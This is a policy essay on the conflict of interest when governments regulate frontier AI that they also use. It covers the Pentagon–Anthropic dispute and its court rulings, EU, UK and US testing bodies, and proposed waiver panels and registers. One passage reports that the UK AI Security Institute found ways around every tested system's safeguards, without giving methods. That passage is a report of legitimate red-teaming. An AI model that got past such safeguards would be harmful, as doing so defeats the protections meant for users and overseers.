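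In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum of April 2025 tells civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, and keep people in charge of important decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these steps if following it would increase overall risk or interfere with critical operations. The officer has to report waivers to the budget office and publish a summary of them. But the White House also expects these officers to promote AI within their agencies, which makes them a poor choice to decide when AI can skip testing.

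The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. The Biden administration issued a separate framework for those in October 2024, which forbade some uses, such as removing human control over decisions to launch nuclear weapons. A president can rewrite both this framework and the process for software flaws without Congress.

Secrecy is a good reason for some of these exemptions. If the Pentagon published the weaknesses of a targeting system, enemies could exploit them. But secrecy doesn't rule out checks by people outside the agency that uses the system, because reviewers with security clearances could do them. The board on software flaws already has members from several departments and makes its decisions in secret.

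### The Pentagon against Anthropic

When the law sets few limits on military AI, a supplier's contract may contain the most specific ones. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a person deciding. The company had no technical way to enforce these terms and could not see what the military asked Claude to do. The Pentagon accepted the terms for some time and gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the court's order.

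In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not foreseen how much AI could do with information about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had never raised these concerns and that no supplier would have a veto over the military.

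A promise to obey the law binds the Pentagon less than it would bind a private customer, because the government writes some of the rules itself and can change them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is one such rule. "Lawful" is still a reasonable limit for a customer to propose, and it excludes some uses. For example, the Constitution restricts searches of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a status that Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as too dangerous to buy and the second treated it as essential.

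Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, giving those that relied on them up to six months. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and issued the formal designation in early March. Civilian agencies obeyed quickly, and the next day even the independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to authorise Claude.

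The government still wanted the technology. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that the court cited, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February. It told The Intercept that its contract also rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon may have accepted terms from OpenAI close to those it refused from Anthropic. But the wording could differ in important ways, and the government blacked out the whole section on oversight. Two other documents recorded a Pentagon request that OpenAI's model refuse as few military instructions as possible. Both sides said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final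 contract contained no such provision.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, but later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin found that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had installed it. That left only the government's claim that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). It had already appealed Lin's temporary order in April, according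 to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which heard the case under the other law, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered necessary, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). That fear concerns future versions of Claude, so it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic can access the installed one. The court had already refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

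On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary to interpret key parts of the law when Congress's own words point to different threats. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out, and Michael told reporters that by early September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other companies' models.

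Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda, makes the best case for the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that a military can't plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The argument also has a democratic side, since Americans can vote out the president who commands the military but not Amodei. Still, the argument justifies ending the contract much better than it justifies telling contractors to stop buying Claude for work unrelated to defence.

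Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, and an ordinary customer who disliked the terms could have withheld that amount. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", a loss that only a customer with the powers of a government could threaten.

The dispute began because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, but that doesn't explain the whole episode. Lin concluded that the main motive was to punish a critic, and Hegseth could have had unrestricted AI from other companies without punishing anyone. Other suppliers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses, which may make them less willing to ask for limits that the law doesn't require.

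### Governments that regulate the makers

Governments that use frontier AI have also imposed duties on the companies that make it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

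California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law in September 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. At the time, his administration was bringing generative AI into state offices.

These laws are evidence against the idea that governments will leave AI companies alone because they need their products, but they are consistent with governments protecting their own use. A government can reasonably want its suppliers to be careful and also want nobody to inspect what it does with their products, and the EU AI Act gives it both. The Commission is also a limited test of how self-interest affects a regulator that uses AI, because it has no army and most of the companies it regulates are American.

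In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding duties that the EU's draft AI Act placed on makers of general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France was home to the start-up Mistral, and Germany to Aleph Alpha. The final Act still included binding duties. The three governments mainly wanted to promote an industry, and that interest can weaken rules even when a government hardly uses the technology.

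### Who tests the models?

A government body that tests AI models can embarrass the companies that supply other parts of the government, so it matters who that body answers to. The EU's AI Office is fairly separate from the armies and intelligence agencies that might buy the models, because it is part of the Commission and they belong to the member states. But the AI Office is also responsible for encouraging Europeans to develop and use AI, so it promotes the industry it supervises.

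The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to the buyers because it belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also builds AI tools for civil servants. In 2025 the department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore how their models could improve public services. The government set up the institute in 2023 without the legal power to demand access to models, so a company that disliked the institute's findings could in principle stop cooperating.

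This arrangement does not appear to have made the institute timid. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, including systems from companies its department worked with. That is good evidence that the institute can publish bad news about suppliers, but weaker evidence about the government's own conduct, because the institute mostly publishes tests of companies' models, not of how ministries use them.

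The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is in the Commerce Department, separate from the Pentagon. The Trump administration gave the centre that name in June 2025 and also asked it to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation. The centre therefore has to find faults in American models and also defend their makers abroad. Congress took a similar dual role away from the Atomic Energy Commission.

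Its separation from the Pentagon may not protect it much either, since the president directs both departments. The Commerce Department was among the agencies that took steps to follow Trump's order against Anthropic, though Lin did not rule against it, finding too little evidence that it had made a final decision. A tester in that department might hesitate to report that Anthropic's next model was the safest on the market.

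### Money for campaigns

AI companies and their investors can also benefit legislators more personally, by helping them get elected. Leading the Future, a super PAC whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025. It wants one national AI law instead of many state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

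Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. Other legislators could conclude that sponsoring such laws would make them targets too, although the rival network might support them if they did. This influence comes from the industry, not from the government's own use of AI, so it would remain even if no official used AI.

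## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and what would reduce the conflict of interest?

American legislators and the US government both make rules for a technology they use, but they have different rivals, and different people suffer from their mistakes.

| | AI in campaigns | Frontier AI in government |
|---|---|---|
| Can rivals hurt each other equally? | Any party can buy the same tools, though Republicans used them far more in 2026 | No domestic rival has an army; a few foreign governments could do comparable harm |
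| Is the harm visible and personal? | Yes, the fake shows the politician's own face | Mostly not; it falls on people whom officials rarely meet |
| Does power change hands? | Often | Presidents change, but the agencies stay |
| Can courts review the rule? | Yes, and judges have blocked several laws | Sometimes, but judges tend to defer on national security |
| How much use is secret? | Little, because an ad has to reach voters | Much of what armies and intelligence agencies do |
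| How dependent is the rule-maker? | A campaign can do without AI | Agencies are building it into their daily work |

### Rivals, victims and courts

The lack of a domestic rival probably matters most. In the two-party example, each side accepted a ban because it had more to fear from the other's deepfakes than to gain from its own. The party out of power in Washington doesn't control the army or spy satellites. So a defence secretary who accepts limits on military AI gives something up without getting a matching promise from an opponent at home.

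Deepfakes also hurt the people who write the rules. Ilana Rubel could tell an Idaho committee that any of its members might be the next target, but no senator expects an AI targeting system to strike her house by mistake. The victims of such a mistake would mostly live abroad, and officials might never admit to it. Politicians can, however, be targets of domestic surveillance. Congress limited it by law in 1978, after learning that presidents of both parties had used intelligence agencies against their critics. The parties' fear of each other could still lead them to agree on limits to domestic surveillance.

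Changes of power have mixed effects on the conflict of interest. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that Democrats will take over the majority when the new Congress meets in January 2027. A party that expects to lose the White House from time to time should want limits on what any president can do to Americans with AI. But the NSA has the same uses for a model whoever is president. Rules that a president writes alone also tend not to last. President Trump rescinded President Biden's framework for AI in national security in June 2026, when it was less than 20 months old.

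Courts are a weaker check on frontier AI than on election deepfakes, mainly because fewer people can sue. People flagged as suspects by a secret system usually don't know it, whereas a satirist knows that a deepfake law restricts him. In one respect, though, limits on government AI are easier to write. The First Amendment gives the Pentagon no right to free speech, so Congress could restrict the Pentagon's AI without facing the challenge that defeated California's deepfake law. A president might still object that Congress was interfering with his command of the military.

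Secrecy makes self-interest harder to detect. Patel (2025), reviewing a book by the law professor Ashley Deeks, describes its central idea as a "double black box", in which secret programmes use AI that is hard to understand. Deeks argues in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values* that secrecy can also make policy worse, because fewer people work on it. Researchers can count AI ads and compare them with fines, but they often can't find the rules for military AI because many are unpublished. When they find no rule, they can't tell whether one exists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence for that reason.

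The government's dependence on AI gives it another reason to be lenient. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States relies on a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). The Pentagon moved most of its classified work from Claude to other AI companies within about six months, so it can leave one supplier. But a strict rule for the whole industry would affect all its suppliers.

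For these reasons, the election record probably understates how lenient a government will be about its own use of frontier AI.

### Can fear of other countries help?

The mutual fear that is missing at home could exist between the United States and foreign governments, but American law doesn't bind those governments. A limit on American autonomous weapons would therefore not protect American soldiers from Chinese or Russian ones. Fear of rivals can then become an argument against restraint. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which replaced Biden's framework, Trump wrote that competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and ordered American agencies to adopt military AI faster.

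A treaty could bind both sides, but no court or police force could reliably punish a great power for breaking it. The main penalty would be that the other side stops complying too. Suppose that each country gains 2 a year from using a weapon and loses 3 a year when its rival does, as in the even version of the two-party example. They agree to give it up for *N* years. One country cheats and stays hidden for *T* years, gaining 2 a year. Its rival then finds out, and both use the weapon for the remaining years, at −1 a year each. The cheat's total is

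2*T* − (*N* − *T*) = 3*T* − *N*

Keeping the agreement is worth 0, so a country gains by cheating if *T*, the time it can stay hidden, is more than a third of *N*, the length of the agreement. In a nine-year agreement, it would gain if it could stay hidden for more than three years.

The history of arms control suggests that limits work better when each side can check the other's compliance. American and Soviet satellites could count missile silos, and the two countries agreed limits on missiles in 1972. The treaty banning biological weapons, which countries began signing the same year, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme for most of the next two decades. Military AI looks closer to biological weapons, because satellite images can't show whether a drone chooses its own targets. The data centres that train frontier models are easier to spot, so limits on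 training might be easier to check than limits on use.

Countries are more likely to agree on limits to AI where their own use of it endangers them. Deeks told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that a clash of AI cyber tools could escalate into full conflict "almost accidentally". An AI system that launched nuclear weapons by mistake would be a disaster for its owner too, so a country has reason to avoid such a system even if its rivals don't. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement may have been easy to reach because neither military wanted to hand over the decision anyway.

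A US Senate committee made a similar distinction in June 2026. It approved a ban on using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, but not a senator's proposal to ban AI in choosing nuclear targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). AI is probably more useful to the military for choosing targets than for deciding to launch, which makes that use harder to give up.

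### The case for rule-makers who are users

Government users know things that an outside regulator would struggle to learn. The NSA breaks into foreign computer networks, so its staff can judge better than most people whether an AI model's hacking skills are new and dangerous. Trump relied on that expertise in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models have strong enough cyber skills to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

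A big customer can also set terms faster than Congress can regulate an industry. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, to use the Pentagon's purchasing power this way. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), within 72 hours of discovery. They would have seven days to report important vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour, and would have to confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Civilians use models from the same companies, so better security for the Pentagon could protect them too.

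Users also have a direct interest in reliability, since no commander wants a model that fails in battle or that an enemy has tampered with. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that contractors build commercial models into military systems, so a weakness at one AI company can spread through the supply chain. Nguyen argues that the government can manage its dependence by testing what it buys and writing standards into contracts. Civilian rules affect the products that armies buy even when the rules exempt armies, so the Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) urges defence officials to help write them.

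This is a good case for involving users, but it doesn't show that they should decide their own limits. Customers want a product that works for them, and a surveillance system can be accurate, secure and easy to control while being used to watch people nobody should be watching. Trump's memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but it leaves the commanders and agency heads who use the systems responsible for obeying the ban.

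A buyer can also use its bargaining power to remove safeguards. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Breaking Defense interprets this as a threat to any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The wording may be narrower, because a restriction in a contract differs from a switch that turns the system off, but few suppliers will want to risk a contract to test that reading.

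The order on covered models mixes the roles of tester and user in a similar way. The NSA could use its 30 days both to measure a model's hacking skills and to work out how to use them. The Congressional Research Service describes the agencies' task as assessing both defensive and offensive uses. The order allows for restrictions on what the government does with a model during this period, but leaves the details to a framework that officials reportedly finished in early August and declined to publish, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) discussed which models it might cover.

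Users can share their knowledge without having the final say. NSA staff could run the tests and explain the results to someone with no use for the model, who would then decide what to do. Users should probably set the technical standards for what they buy, but someone else should decide when they may skip a safeguard that protects others.

### Changing who decides

Separating the buyer from the regulator would let officials find fault with a model with less risk of losing a useful tool or angering a colleague. It would also make a regulator's decisions easier to trust. On 12 June 2026, while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to its newest models because of a possible hacking risk. Some people wondered whether the court fight had influenced the order, and allies of the administration denied that it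 had, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August, AI companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts while they worked with the White House on secret safety measures.

A draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would partly address the conflict of interest. It would move the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, out of the standards institute that houses it. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the centre would get the power to write regulations and $100 million a year. That sum is roughly what the Pentagon could have paid Anthropic per year under its 2025 contract. Bullock likes these provisions but opposes the draft as written because it would override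 a wide range of state AI laws for three years.

The new centre would still depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) cites news reports from June suggesting that the administration had asked the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission had little clear effect on its own, and the same may be true here. The money and legal powers in the draft would probably matter more than the move. A separate regulator could also become too cautious, as supporters of nuclear power say the NRC did.

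Independent rule-writing goes further, because it takes the drafting away from people who would otherwise write their own exemptions. The Brennan Center wants Congress to create an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Patel and Toomey have proposed an oversight authority specifically for national security AI. Congress has used a similar remedy for its own conflict of interest. Members fought so hard to keep military bases in their districts that hardly any major base closed in the decade before 1988. Congress then let commissions draw up lists of bases to close, and each list took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. Hundreds of sites closed over five rounds.

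A state could do the same with deepfakes by having a commission draft a law that legislators vote on without amendments. But the base closures went ahead if Congress did nothing, whereas a deepfake law would still need a majority. The drawback of an independent commission is that voters can't remove it if it gets the rules wrong. Independent rule-makers can also have interests of their own, as Brazil's electoral court does.

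Vermeule suggests delaying a law's start date as one way to keep lawmakers from knowing who will benefit from it. This suits rules for campaigns better than rules for intelligence agencies. An agency, unlike a party, can be sure that it will still gain from AI when a delayed rule takes effect, and a technical rule may be useless by then. The main drawback for campaigns is that several elections would pass without the law, and the evidence for the idea is mostly Vermeule's reasoning. The EU also phased in its AI Act, but that gave companies time to prepare and did little to hide who would benefit.

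A one-way delay might work better for agencies. A president could tighten the limits on the government's own AI immediately, but any loosening would take effect only after the next presidential election. Under such a law, Trump's replacement for Biden's framework could not have taken effect until 2029. An agency that urgently needed looser limits would have to ask Congress, which would sometimes be too slow.

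Outside enforcement addresses the leniency that Konisky and Teodoro found when governments police other governments, but Trump's June order includes little of it. Hickok notes that the order gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and requires no unclassified summaries for Congress. Both the order and the memorandum state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court.

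The independence of outside reviewers depends on how they are funded. Illinois has passed a law under which AI companies choose and pay their own safety auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete by being easy on their customers. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would address this with federal licences for auditors and rules on conflicts of interest. The Pentagon has a similar problem with its own testers. The Senate committee wants the department's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress could help by setting the office's budget itself. Outside checks also take time, and giving more people access to secrets increases the risk of leaks.

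### Making officials explain themselves

Agencies can weaken a rule without changing it by granting themselves waivers. Requiring written reasons makes this harder to do quietly, and Congress imposed that requirement on the Pentagon in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. If the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must tell the congressional defence committees which weapons the waiver covers, why it granted the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last, according to *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025). The act doesn't limit the number of waivers, and voters may never see the reasons because they go to the committees.

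Trump's memorandum has a weaker version. An agency that wants to keep a supplier it should have dropped must report the exception within 30 days, but only to two White House aides. They work for the president, who wants agencies to adopt AI faster, so they are unlikely to object that an agency is using too much AI.

Giving written reasons requires little except staff time. The risk is that agencies will cite "operational need" in every waiver and nobody will learn anything. A useful explanation would include the safeguard being waived, why the agency can't meet it, what the agency will do instead and an end date. Legislators could do the same for each exemption in a deepfake law.

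Public registers address a more basic problem, that people may not know a system exists. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) concluded that governments increasingly regulate AI in the market but don't account for how they use it to exercise their own power. Canada publishes a register of federal AI systems, but *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) found that departments differed widely in how they applied and documented the official requirements. Many of the listed systems relied on tools from international companies, notably Microsoft, so even an inconsistent register can show how much a government depends on its suppliers. It is less clear whether listing a system changes what a department does.

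American civilian agencies publish AI inventories too, but can leave some uses out. In 2023 the Brennan Center asked the White House budget office to oversee these omissions. If a register depends on agencies being willing to list their own systems, it will probably be least complete for the uses that most need public scrutiny.

### Rules that bind the rule-makers

The most direct remedy for self-exemption is to apply the rule to the people who wrote it, as Minnesota and South Korea did when they put winning candidates' seats at risk. Legislators can also bind the agencies they oversee. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished in June 2026, would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and shut them down, and that the weapons record how they select targets. It would also require the Pentagon to collect reports of failures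 and near misses in one place.

Most of the text follows a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. Republican senators were therefore willing to limit a military that a Republican president commands. They gave up less than Minnesota's legislators, though, because senators don't operate weapons. They also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and their protections against domestic surveillance were less specific than those in other Democratic bills. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's had cleared only the committee. The two chambers could still drop the AI rules when they negotiate a final version.

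Such rules hinder the military more in some situations than in others. Keeping records of targets barely slows a weapon down, but waiting for a person to approve every shot could be fatal for a ship facing dozens of incoming missiles. A rule that treats these cases differently would be easier for the military to accept because it would seem less naive.

### Applying the remedies to an exemption

Suppose an American intelligence agency wants to use a frontier model to search phone-location data it has bought and flag people in the United States who may be working for a foreign government. The duties that civilian agencies have for high-impact AI would not apply, because the search tool counts as a national security system.

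Biden's framework set minimum practices for high-impact uses, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), but Toh points out that agencies had sweeping discretion to waive them. Trump's memorandum told officials to write a new policy within 90 days that matches the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate", with a classified annex for sensitive matters. EPIC considers this a removal of protections, while Horowitz sees more continuity than change. They differ because the new memorandum keeps the principle that people are accountable for AI but doesn't contain the old framework's specific bans and duties.

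Congress could begin by replacing the blanket exemption with the civilian duties. The agency would have to measure how often the model flags innocent people, and an analyst would have to check each flag before anyone acted on it. If the agency couldn't meet one of these duties, it could ask for a waiver of up to a year, which is also the longest exception Trump's memorandum allows for keeping a supplier. A panel of people from outside the agency with security clearances would decide whether to grant the waiver.

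| | Now | With the remedies | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A separate policy and a classified annex | Civilian duties, written into law | Test results that expose weaknesses |
| Who grants exemptions | The executive branch | A panel outside the agency | The evidence the panel sees |
| Reasons | No general duty to publish them | Full reasons to Congress, a short version for the public | Targets, sources and methods |
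| Public register | The system need not appear | Agency, broad purpose, waived duty and end date | The model, the data and the search terms |
| Enforcement | Agency leaders, inspectors general and congressional committees | The same, plus GAO audits and a yearly count of waivers | Individual case files |

The public entry could be a single line: "Searches purchased data about people in the United States; analyst review waived until June 2028." A foreign spy would learn little he didn't already assume, but an American senator or journalist would learn that nobody has to check what the model flags, and could ask why. Where even a system's existence is sensitive, the panel could withhold the entry but still include the waiver in the yearly count. That count should include refusals as well as approvals, unlike the government's count of software flaws, which covers only one of the two outcomes.

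The panel might still approve everything. The secret court that reviews intelligence surveillance refused about a dozen of roughly 34,000 requests in its first 34 years. That figure exaggerates how lenient the judges were, because they often had the government change a request before ruling on it. But for most of that time they heard only the government's side. In 2015 Congress provided for outside lawyers to present other arguments in important cases. The waiver panel would need such lawyers from the start.

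A president could also disable the panel by removing its members. In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, and left it without a quorum. Fixed terms would protect members only if courts enforced them. Congress could reduce the temptation by making every waiver expire on its end date even if the panel cannot meet, so that an agency would need a working panel to renew its exemption.
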